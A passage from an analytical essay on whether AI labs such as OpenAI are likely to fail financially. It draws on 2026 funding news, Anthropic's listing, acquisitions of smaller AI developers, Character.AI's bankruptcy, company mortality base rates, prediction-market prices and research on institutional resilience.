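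Many of the investors also had reasons to buy the shares beyond their value. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion. Amazon rents computing power to OpenAI and Nvidia makes the chips it runs on, so some of their money comes back to them as sales. Blankenhorn recognized this in 2024, when he called OpenAI's backers "co-conspirators" who had to buy in because a failure would have hurt them too. That is a good explanation of why the bankruptcy he was predicting did not happen.

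The two inputs are also linked, because fast revenue growth lowers burn and attracts investors, while disappointing growth does the opposite. A lab's runway can therefore look long for years and then shrink abruptly, so a long history of successful funding rounds is weaker evidence about the next one than it seems.

### The revenue correction of October 2026

In late September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that documents OpenAI had given to investors put it at nearly $50 billion. The Reuters account, carried in the Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*, said that Reuters could not verify this independently. But Axios, which had been among the first to publish the higher figure, also reported the lower one in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion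 less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

The two figures differ in how sales through partners are counted. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service from Anthropic, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. Mills reports that the $70 billion was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method. According to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, the $40 billion run rate that the press reported in August was inflated in the same way.

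So OpenAI had not lost $20 billion of sales. The correction does not change its runway either, since the partners' cut adds the same amount to revenue and to expenses. It mainly damaged OpenAI's credibility, shortly before the company needed investors to trust its figures. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. Counted the same way, the two companies were nearly level, so the lower figure makes OpenAI look much further behind than it was.

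### A difficult round for OpenAI and a record listing for Anthropic

In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of November, it had cut its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and was struggling to raise even that, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). An adviser to wealthy investors told the newspaper that none of the adviser's clients wanted to take part. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was about $13.5 billion.

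Newspapers around the world printed these details, but nearly all of the details came from one Financial Times report, so the repetition doesn't make them more certain. Some of the Financial Times's sources were investors, who may get a better price if demand looks weak. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار* ("OpenAI struggles to raise $20 billion") reports that OpenAI had already closed about $11 billion of the round on 6 November, so the difficulty was in finding the other $9 billion.

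In March, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. Eight months later, in a falling market, it was asking investors to accept a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% higher. Raising $20 billion at that valuation means selling about 1.6% of the company, and at half that valuation, about 3.2%. The existing owners would hate such a fall in price, but having to sell another 1.6% of the company would not be a collapse.

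Anthropic had much less trouble. On 18 November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, above the range it had first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, though part of that fulfilled earlier promises. Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion after fees. The shares closed 17% up on their first day, valuing Anthropic well above the $1.5 trillion implied by the offer price, although some investors had talked of $2 trillion in the summer.

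Anthropic's results explain much of the difference. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reported that the company's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October. The Financial Times put its latest quarterly operating loss at $567 million, about one twenty-fourth of OpenAI's.

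At that rate of loss, $104.8 billion would last Anthropic 46 years. That estimate is not credible, because Anthropic has signed computing deals that will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, most of which is not yet due. Critics used the same misleading calculation to predict OpenAI's bankruptcy. In both cases it is based on constant spending and revenue, when both are changing every month.

Anthropic's listing also tested part of Zitron's August argument. He had expected its accounts to look dreadful, and thought that if it listed first, OpenAI would have no viable way to follow. Investors evidently liked the accounts better than he did, but he seems to have been right that the listing would hurt OpenAI. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from the listing. The PitchBook analysts had warned of this in the spring, reasoning that the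 first lab to list would set the standard by which investors judged the others.

### The case for a collapse in December 2026

Critics can now argue that OpenAI in particular has promised to spend more than it can raise. This is a better argument than they had in 2024 because it doesn't depend on claiming that customers don't want AI or that investors won't fund it. Anthropic has shown that both will pay.

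Zitron estimates that OpenAI needs at least $800 billion by the end of 2030 to meet its commitments, including about $147 billion for computing by the end of 2027. Other estimates range from about $600 billion to the PitchBook analysts' $1.15 trillion, and they differ partly because they cover different contracts and periods. The companies that supplied most of the money in OpenAI's last funding round may not be able to do so again. SoftBank has borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, Amazon is spending more cash than it generates, and Nvidia's chief executive has said that its $30 billion investment in OpenAI was probably its last. Investors who want to own part of a leading AI lab can now buy Anthropic shares on the stock market. OpenAI could borrow, but it has no official credit rating, which makes loans more expensive.

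These weaknesses could make one another worse, so a collapse could happen quickly even though its causes had been visible for years. If OpenAI accepts a much lower valuation, SoftBank's OpenAI shares will be worth less as security for its loan, and employees will have less reason to stay. Suppliers might then ask for payment in advance, which would use up cash faster. A weak stock market in early 2027 could also prevent the listing, and OpenAI would then have to return to the private investors who had just been reluctant to pay.

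There are also good reasons to doubt that OpenAI will collapse. The company told the Financial Times that its run rate had grown by 70% in the third quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. That forecast is ambitious, but OpenAI's run rate had already reached $50 billion in September, almost half that amount.

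OpenAI's spending commitments are probably less firm than the totals suggest. Critics complain that some of the pledges are not binding, which is a fair objection if the company uses them to impress investors, but non-binding pledges can't bankrupt it. OpenAI could delay data centres, cancel projects or pay some suppliers in shares, as it has done before. This would save cash, though it would hurt the company's chances of leading the industry and might badly damage suppliers that had built for it.

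The timing looks especially difficult for Mallaby. OpenAI does not publish its cash balance, so outsiders can only make a rough check. If it had no cash in March apart from the $122 billion, has since received all of that money, and raises nothing after the $11 billion in November, it would have to burn an average of about $8.6 billion a month from the end of March to run out by mid-July 2027. Its latest operating loss averages $4.5 billion a month, including pay in shares. Large deposits on data centres or a jump in spending could close the gap. Without something like that, OpenAI would still have money at Mallaby's deadline.

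Some people who know the industry well expect a milder outcome. Writers at the Financial Times suggested that OpenAI risks becoming "the Lyft to an Uber", a permanent second, but thought it was too soon to say that it had missed its chance to lead, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). In April the investor Jai Das went further, calling OpenAI "the Netscape of AI" in The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). Netscape dominated web browsing in the mid-1990s, lost its lead to Microsoft and sold itself to AOL. A similar fate for OpenAI would count as a lab failure by the definition used here, although Netscape never went bankrupt.

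### What the missed deadlines leave open

The expired deadlines refute three claims: that OpenAI would be bankrupt by the end of 2024, that it was about to go bankrupt that autumn, and that it could not get past the summer of 2026 without a string of near-miracles. They also count against predicting a bankruptcy date from how long a company's cash will last. The critics had access to roughly the same figures as OpenAI's investors, but the investors' decisions determined when the money would run out.

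The claim that OpenAI's finances cannot last has held up, partly because it is so general. No company can lose $13.5 billion a quarter forever, but the losses could end without a collapse if revenue catches up, or if OpenAI raises its prices or spends less. Anyone who predicts collapse has to explain why none of these will happen in time, and the published arguments are much more detailed about the size of the losses than about why they would continue.

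OpenAI's survival so far doesn't prove that it is safe. In 2024 Zitron thought it needed to raise at least $5 billion a year, and he was wrong that investors would refuse. By August 2026 he thought it needed between $100 billion and $200 billion. If he is even roughly right, OpenAI now needs at least 20 times as much from investors as it did in 2024, and their past funding is weak evidence that they can afford that.

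OpenAI's own projections offer a better test than another guess at a bankruptcy date. By Zitron's account of leaked figures, the company expects to burn $51 billion in 2029 and generate $39 billion in 2030, a swing of $90 billion in one year. OpenAI would have to persuade investors to cover its losses until then. The first big test is the stock market listing it plans for the first half of 2027, just before Mallaby's deadline. If OpenAI raises anything close to what Anthropic did, Mallaby will almost certainly be wrong. If it has to postpone again, it will be negotiating that summer with private investors who know it has few other sources of funding.

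## How often AI labs and comparable companies fail

The critics' forecasts started from OpenAI's accounts. A forecast can also start from the base rate, which is how often comparable companies have failed. AI labs have a short record, and most of them were far smaller than OpenAI. Since early 2024, several developers of AI models have stopped being independent contenders, usually because a larger company took their staff or technology before they ran out of money.

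| Developer | Date | What happened | Warning signs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft hired most of the staff and licensed the models | Little revenue from its chatbot | Absorption |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team, and licensed the technology | Press reports of talks with buyers | Absorption |
| Stability AI | June 2024 | New investors rescued it | Unpaid bills, a search for a buyer, the founder's resignation | Still independent |
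| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google rehired the founders and licensed the technology | High computing costs | Absorption, then bankruptcy in October 2026 |
| xAI | February 2026 | SpaceX bought it | Very heavy spending | Absorption by a sister company |
| Poolside | August 2026 | Nvidia licensed the technology and offered jobs to 109 staff | A failed attempt to raise $2 billion | Absorption |
| Aleph Alpha | September 2026 | It signed a merger agreement with Cohere | It had moved away from competing on its own models | Merger awaiting approval |

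Inflection's end was the most sudden. It had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 at a valuation of about $4 billion, and released a new model less than two weeks before Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of his colleagues. Adept, which was building AI agents to operate office software, said it made its deal with Amazon because it would otherwise have had to spend much of its time raising money for its own models.

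Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, came closest to running out of cash. The press had followed its troubles for about a year when new investors put in a reported $80 million and suppliers forgave roughly $100 million of debt. It was the only lab in the table to stay independent, though its failure had looked the most likely from the outside. Nobody seems to have published a dated probability for any of the endings in the table.

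### Absorption without a collapse

Poolside, founded in 2023 to build AI for programming, had six weeks in late 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. The company kept working but concluded that by 2027 it would not have enough computing power to compete with the best models.

Nvidia then agreed to pay $6 billion to license Poolside's software, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026). Poolside insisted in a letter to its investors that this was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (buying a company to get its staff). The three founders are staying, and Nvidia is investing another $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. But Nvidia gets the technology and most of the engineers, so the deal is an absorption by the definition used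 here. The investors probably don't consider it a failure, since they should receive the $6 billion by the end of 2027.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI fits the definition even less well, because Elon Musk controlled both companies. xAI formally lost its independence but kept releasing models. Someone who predicted in 2025 that a leading lab would soon stop being independent could claim to have been right, but few people would call the purchase a collapse.

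The German company Aleph Alpha declined more slowly. It first tried to compete with its own large models, then turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI, according to Inc. Russia. Its planned merger with the Canadian developer Cohere became public in April 2026, five months before the two signed. By then Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing on large models, so its disappearance was not a shock.

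Smaller companies are also acquired, without attracting much notice. Bishop (2026), in *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*, reported one such purchase in October, made largely for technology that helps models run faster. Deals can also happen very quickly. Exame's *Na era da IA, crescer pode significar ser comprado — ou desaparecer* (2026) reports that Google paid $2.4 billion in July 2025 to license the technology of Windsurf, which made AI programming tools, and to hire its chief executive and core researchers. OpenAI had just failed to buy the company for $3 billion. Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf within days and soon laid off 30 of the roughly 200 remaining employees.

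### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people design AI characters and chat with them. After Google rehired its two founders in 2024, Character.AI stopped developing its own foundation models, according to BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?*, and continued as a consumer business. In 2025 it spent $18.5 million a month, mostly on computing. Its revenue that December was $2.8 million.

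Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* puts the company's computing costs from January to August 2026 at $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month, while monthly revenue rose to a peak of $5.3 million. Even at that peak, revenue would not have covered the average monthly computing bill, let alone staff and legal costs. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

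Character.ai's legal trouble was public well before that. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle lawsuits from families who claimed that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the chatbots. Kentucky accused the company in January of preying on children, and Pennsylvania sued in May. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company itself said its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs.

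Disney had already hired most of Character.AI's staff. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* ("Disney took 66 of 86 employees") reports that Disney expects to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the $20 million it offered for a licence to the technology. Representatives of 41 states complained that the hiring had made Character.AI less attractive to other bidders. A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app and brand with a bid worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The two bids total about 5% of the $1 billion at which investors valued Character.AI in 2023. The sales were not final on 4 December because the court hearing was three days away.

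Koebler called Character.AI's bankruptcy one of the first dominoes to fall in an AI bubble and wrote that it had happened exactly as critics had said it would. Critics had described the mechanism, in which a company spends far more on computing than its users pay. But they had warned about AI companies in general rather than forecasting this failure, and Character.AI had stopped competing to build leading models two years before it went bankrupt. BetaKit argued that the company was a "wrapper" around models it paid to use, so its failure was a poor guide to the companies that make them. That may go too far, since the assets for sale include AI models. Still, the case is better evidence about cheap consumer chatbots than about OpenAI, which has business customers and much more money.

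### How often listed companies disappear

Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but very good data exist on companies in general. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a standard financial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them, so the deaths include thriving companies bought by rivals as well as bankrupt ones.

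The half-life of a group of companies is the time it takes for half of them to disappear. Counting only companies that appeared and disappeared within the study period gave a half-life of about 7 years, but this left out the survivors, which are the longest-lived. Methods that included the survivors gave between 10.5 and 12 years. A company's risk of disappearing hardly changed with age, except that it was somewhat lower in the first few years after listing.

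If companies face a constant yearly hazard λ, the share surviving after t years is e^(−λt). If half of companies disappear within 10.5 years, λ is ln 2 / 10.5, or about 6.6% a year. The chance that a company disappears within 18 months, the period in Mallaby's prediction about OpenAI, is then 1 − e^(−0.066 × 1.5), or about 9%. With a half-life of 7 years it would be 14%, and with 12 years a little over 8%.

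Most of that 9% comes from causes other than running out of money. The last column below shows the 9% multiplied by each cause's share of deaths.

| Cause of death | Share of deaths | Chance within 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% | 4.3% |
| Other | 28.0% | 2.6% |
| No longer listed | 15.2% | 1.4% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Going private and other changes of form | 4.0% | 0.4% |

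Bankruptcy and liquidation together come to about 0.75%, or one company in 130. The large "other" category may include more failures. Even if every death in it were a failure, the figure would be 3.4%, still well below 9%.

British data are similar. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) describes a study by Geoff Meeks and Geoffrey Whittington of larger British companies listed in London between 1948 and 2018. About half survived any ten-year period, except just after the Second World War, when controls on takeovers helped more of them survive. Of the companies that disappeared, 1,555 (83%) were taken over and 89 (about 5%) failed outright. Of 1,513 companies, 19 lasted the full 70 years, compared with the roughly 12 that a steady 50% survival rate per decade would have left.

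These rates are for a single named company. If six leading labs each had a 9% chance of disappearing within 18 months, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be about 45%. The chance of at least one bankruptcy or liquidation would be only 4% or 5%. On these rates alone, a prediction that some leading lab will disappear is therefore much more likely to come true than a prediction that OpenAI will go bankrupt.

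AI developers may disappear faster than listed companies, depending on how many there were to begin with. The four counted here as having disappeared, Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Aleph Alpha, were all established by mid-2023. If there were a dozen serious developers at that point, they disappeared at about 12% a year over the next three and a half years, nearly twice the rate for listed companies. If there were 20, the rate was about 6%, slightly below that for listed companies. There is no agreed list of developers, and leaving out obscure companies that survived makes the rate look higher.

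### Lehman Brothers and WeWork

Lehman Brothers, a 158-year-old American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 with more than $600 billion of debt. The last stage of its collapse took about a week, during which talks with a Korean investor failed, the share price nearly halved in a day, and lenders and trading partners cut back their dealings with the bank.

Lehman was already weak at the end of 2007. It had about $31 of assets for every dollar of its shareholders' money, so a fall of little more than 3% in the assets' value would have wiped the shareholders out. It paid for many of those assets with very short-term loans. Its rival Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008 for similar reasons, and that spring the hedge-fund manager David Einhorn publicly attacked Lehman's accounts. In June Lehman reported a loss of $2.8 billion. Yet the main credit-rating agencies still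 rated it investment grade just before it failed.

WeWork leased offices for many years and rented them out for much shorter periods. In January 2019 SoftBank invested at a valuation of $47 billion. In August WeWork published its stock market listing documents, which showed a 2018 loss of about $1.9 billion on revenue of $1.8 billion, and about $47 billion in future rent owed. Investors balked, the founder stepped down as chief executive, and by late October SoftBank was rescuing the company at a valuation of about $8 billion.

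WeWork's valuation collapsed within a couple of months in 2019, but the company did not go bankrupt until November 2023. SoftBank kept it going, and even the pandemic, which emptied its offices, took years to bankrupt it. Anyone who had read the 2019 documents and predicted bankruptcy within 18 months would have been right about the business but wrong about the date.

OpenAI looks more like WeWork than like Lehman. Like WeWork, it relies on SoftBank and has made long-term commitments that depend on revenue it doesn't yet have. Its shareholders can refuse to buy more shares but can't demand their money back overnight, as Lehman's lenders in effect could. Heavier borrowing would bring it closer to Lehman's position. The WeWork comparison is also imperfect, because WeWork never had growth comparable to OpenAI's.

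People remember both companies because they failed, so their histories show what the warning signs looked like but not how often companies with the same signs survive. Morgan Stanley had about as much debt relative to its shareholders' money as Lehman did, and it is still in business, partly because of help from a Japanese investor and the American government.

### Above or below the base rate

A lab that loses billions of dollars a quarter needs new investors every year to pay its bills, unlike the average listed company. If each yearly attempt to raise money had a 10% chance of failing, that risk alone would be larger than a listed company's 6.6% yearly risk of disappearing for any reason. If half of the failed attempts ended in bankruptcy, the lab would face a 5% bankruptcy risk each year, about ten times the rate for listed companies. Poolside's six-week deadline shows how little time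 a lab may have to find the money.

An AI lab also has less to sell than a manufacturer if it fails. Its models quickly become outdated, it often rents its computers, and its researchers can leave. Disney spent far more on Character.AI's former employees than the company could have raised by auctioning everything it owned.

Other factors lower the bankruptcy risk. Nvidia and the big cloud companies may rescue a lab to keep it as a customer, as OpenAI's funding rounds suggest. Daepp and colleagues also found that companies that were larger when they first listed tended to live longer. They suggested that the money from a listing may protect a company for several years, which would help Anthropic after its November listing.

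Strategic value raises the risk of absorption, at least for smaller labs. A company that might rescue a lab may prefer to hire its best people and license its technology, which avoids the regulatory review that a purchase can bring. OpenAI is much less likely to be absorbed, because only a handful of companies could afford it and competition authorities would probably object to most of them.

A small lab that needs cash is probably more likely than average to disappear, mostly by being absorbed into another company. OpenAI looks less likely than average to be sold outright and more likely to go bankrupt, but the average bankruptcy rate is so low that even several times that rate would still be low.

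### What prediction markets say

On Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 5 cents implies a probability of about 5%. Few contracts cover the failure of a leading lab. People have bet much more on which company will have the best model at the end of a given month, but those bets don't measure the risk that a company will become insolvent.

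Other websites republish Polymarket's prices. PolymarketScan and Orrery (2026) each tracked the bankruptcy contract on a page titled *Will OpenAI announce bankruptcy before 2027?* Two nearly identical contracts covered whether anyone would agree to acquire OpenAI. Their prices come from Orrery's *Will OpenAI be acquired before 2027?* and *OpenAI acquired before 2027?*, and their trading figures from Struct's *Will OpenAI be acquired before 2027?* and *OpenAI acquired before 2027*.

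| Contract, ending 31 December 2026 | Price | Date of price | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces bankruptcy | 2.9% | 13 May 2026 | $10,713 |
| OpenAI announces bankruptcy | 5% | 18 May 2026 | Not shown |
| OpenAI is acquired (larger contract) | 8% | 25 April 2026 | $782,880 by 27 April |
| OpenAI is acquired (smaller contract) | 11% | 25 April 2026 | About $2,000 by 12 June |

These prices are high compared with the base rates. A 2.9% chance of bankruptcy over seven and a half months is equivalent to about 4.6% a year, roughly nine times the rate of bankruptcy and liquidation among listed companies. OpenAI had also just completed its largest funding round, which should have made bankruptcy that year very unlikely. The 8% chance of a sale is equivalent to about 12% a year, four times the usual rate of mergers, even though hardly anyone could afford to buy the company.

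The two bankruptcy prices also differ, at 2.9% and 5%. Orrery's page showed a rise of only 0.2 percentage points over the previous week, so news probably doesn't explain the gap. In a market with few traders, the best offers to buy and sell can be several cents apart, and one site may show the last trade while another shows the midpoint between those offers.

Prices for unlikely events tend to be too high because correcting them pays badly. Suppose the true chance of bankruptcy was 0.5% and the price was 3 cents. A trader who knew this could buy the opposite side for 97 cents and collect $1 at the end of the year if the company hasn't gone bankrupt. The expected profit is 2.5 cents, or about 2.6%, for tying up the money for more than seven months. Fees or a wide gap between buying and selling prices could wipe out that profit. Someone who enjoys betting on unlikely events, or wants to make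 a point about OpenAI, can push up the price with little money. When the bankruptcy contract stood at 2.9%, only $1,995 was available to trade against. A price also can't fall below zero, so when the true chance is close to zero, nearly all the possible errors are overestimates.

The two acquisition contracts show how long an apparent pricing error can last. The smaller one, priced at 11 cents against 8 for the other, also covered a purchase of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. That may justify a slightly higher price, but probably not a 3-cent gap. A trader could have bet on a sale in the 8-cent contract and against one in the 11-cent contract, paying 97 cents for a nearly certain dollar. But only about $1,600 was available in the smaller contract, so the total profit would have been around $50.

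As of 4 December 2026, OpenAI had neither announced a bankruptcy nor agreed to a sale, and the contracts had less than four weeks to run. If they all resolve "no", the 2.9% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0008, and a 0.5% forecast would have had a score of 0.00003. Both scores are almost perfect, so the result will be very little evidence of which forecast was better. Distinguishing between them would take hundreds of similar contracts.

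## Whether the resilience of institutions should change our confidence

Forecasts of an OpenAI bankruptcy have mostly failed because investors, managers and suppliers acted in ways the forecasters hadn't accounted for. If threatened organisations usually find new money, leaders, rules or owners, then forecasts based on everyone's behaviour staying the same will predict too many collapses, and readers should lower the probabilities. How far to lower them, and whether to do the same with forecasts of a rapid takeoff, depends on the conditions under which organisations adapt.

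### The case for expecting adaptation

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). A society can try to foresee and prevent each danger, or it can build up money, knowledge and spare capacity to cope with whatever happens. He called the second approach resilience. Wildavsky thought prevention worked well against dangers people understood. He favoured resilience against the rest, because resources spent guarding against the wrong danger can't be used when a different one arrives. He wanted people to learn by trial and error, provided the errors were small enough to survive.

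A prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised partly in response, and in Merton's view this slowed the trend. A warning that a company is short of cash could work the same way if it pushes managers to raise money early.

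Merton is better known for describing the opposite effect. In a 1948 essay he told of a sound bank that failed because its depositors believed a rumour that it was insolvent and all withdrew their money. Publicity about a company's weakness can therefore help or hurt it, depending on whether the people who hear the news gain more by rescuing the company or by leaving. OpenAI's critics could excuse a failed forecast by saying that their warnings prevented the collapse, but they would have to show that someone acted on those warnings, since OpenAI was going to look for more money anyway.

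In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet on adaptation against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to run short of resources. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the inflation-adjusted price of the metals rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million, yet the metals lost over half their value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon had argued that when something becomes scarce its price rises, which encourages people to find more of it, use less or switch to a substitute. He was also lucky with the date, since economists who later tried other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

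The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected much broader evidence. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes how Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking experts to forecast political and economic events by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts were less accurate than a simple rule of predicting that the recent past would continue. Experts with one big theory, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worse than "foxes", who drew on many small ideas. The investment research site CXO Advisory notes that this was because hedgehogs overpredicted change.

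Tetlock's experts were overconfident too. In Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, he says that when they claimed to be 80% or 90% sure, they were often right only 60% or 70% of the time, and that they could hardly beat chance more than about a year ahead. Some who had wrongly predicted the break-up of Canada or Nigeria said it was just a matter of time. Blankenhorn did much the same with his prediction of OpenAI's bankruptcy in 2024. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock explains part of the demand for such forecasts by saying that a television producer would rather invite an expert who confidently predicts a coup than one who thinks the government will probably survive.

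Tetlock's results are a good reason to distrust a confident forecast that a company will collapse by a certain month. They are harder to apply to takeoff, because in AI "more of the recent past" means rapid improvement, and the superforecasters of 2022 did badly because they expected less of it. A forecast of an intelligence explosion goes well beyond that trend, so it still deserves some of the same suspicion. It is also unclear how the rule applies to OpenAI beyond the next year or two, because its losses can't keep growing indefinitely.

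### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and their adoption. Drawing on the history of earlier technologies, they expect adoption to take decades. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

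Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of a fast takeoff, but most of their argument is about what happens outside the labs. They say this part would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because a hospital or a law firm would still need years to test the new systems and change how people work. They also doubt that AI research will suddenly become automated, and expect AI's share of that work to grow gradually.

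They advise governments to invest in resilience, for example through early warning systems, incident reporting and better defences against cyberattacks. They also favour several regulators and many competing developers, but admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if they are wrong. They describe their forecast as a median outcome and give no probabilities.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because the early years of a fast transformation can look like a slow one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can put a sound probability on AI catastrophes, because there is no comparable group of past cases. Yet they treat electricity, computers and the internet as comparable cases for adoption. They say this is an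 assumption and that they would drop it if specific evidence went against it. A reader who finds the comparison weak has much less reason to expect decades of adjustment.

### The case against relying on adaptation

In a 1984 paper, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations adapt much less than people suppose. They reasoned that investors, customers and staff prefer organisations that behave reliably, and that reliability comes from fixed routines, which are hard to change. An organisation that replaces its basic goals, lines of authority or technology disrupts those routines and is more likely to fail for a while afterwards. Whether an organisation is flexible also depends on how fast its market changes. A company that needs two years to reorganise can keep up with a market that changes every decade, but not with one that changes every six months.

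Hannan and Freeman concluded that industries adapt mainly because new organisations replace old ones. About half of listed companies disappear within 10 to 12 years while stock markets continue to operate, which fits this view. The AI industry could be very resilient even if individual labs are not.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unplanned ways and are also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows the last with little time or slack. In such systems, small faults combine faster than operators can understand them. Adding safety devices may not help, because each adds more parts that can interact.

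Stories of successful adaptation come mostly from survivors. If 100 companies each have a 40% chance of failing every year, about 22 will still exist after three years, and a business writer could credit each of them with resilience. OpenAI's survival is less misleading, because its critics singled it out before the outcome was known. But people's general belief in corporate resilience probably comes largely from companies they know about only because those companies lasted.

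A long run of false alarms can also make people too sure that the next one is false. Tetlock (2007) recalled in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* that American conservatives in the 1980s were certain the Soviet Union was permanent. Someone who dismissed every forecast of its collapse would have been right for about seventy years but would have missed one of the most important events of the century.

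Some rescues make the eventual failure larger. In the early 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, stay open. Some of them took bigger risks with insured deposits in the hope of recovering, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In a simple tally, each year these lenders stayed open would have counted as evidence of resilience. OpenAI's funding rounds may have had a similar effect, since they let it sign larger contracts. It has now committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

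### Is OpenAI too big to fail?

OpenAI's size might protect it. *You Have No Idea How Screwed OpenAI Is* (Romero, 2025) describes this argument, which the Wall Street Journal columnist Tim Higgins had recently made. A few technology companies accounted for much of America's stock market growth, and OpenAI had signed deals worth more than $1 trillion in total with several of them. Its failure could therefore damage the wider economy, and the government might rescue it, as it did banks in 2008. Romero found this convincing, but gave five reasons why OpenAI might need a rescue, including competition from Google and the loss of business customers to Anthropic.

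The comparison with banks is weak in one respect. When a large bank fails, its customers may lose access to their money and payments can stop. If OpenAI failed, its customers could switch to Claude or Gemini, though its suppliers and shareholders might lose a great deal. The day after Romero's article, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI companies, since others would replace any that failed. He might have changed his mind in a real crisis.

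A government rescue might also end OpenAI's independence. When Bear Stearns nearly failed in 2008, the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan buy it. Creditors did well, but Bear Stearns was no longer an independent company. A similar deal for OpenAI would count as a lab failure as defined here. So the too-big-to-fail argument should lower our estimate of the chance of a disorderly bankruptcy much more than that of a distressed sale. Expecting help may also encourage OpenAI and its suppliers to take larger risks.

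### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but on Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

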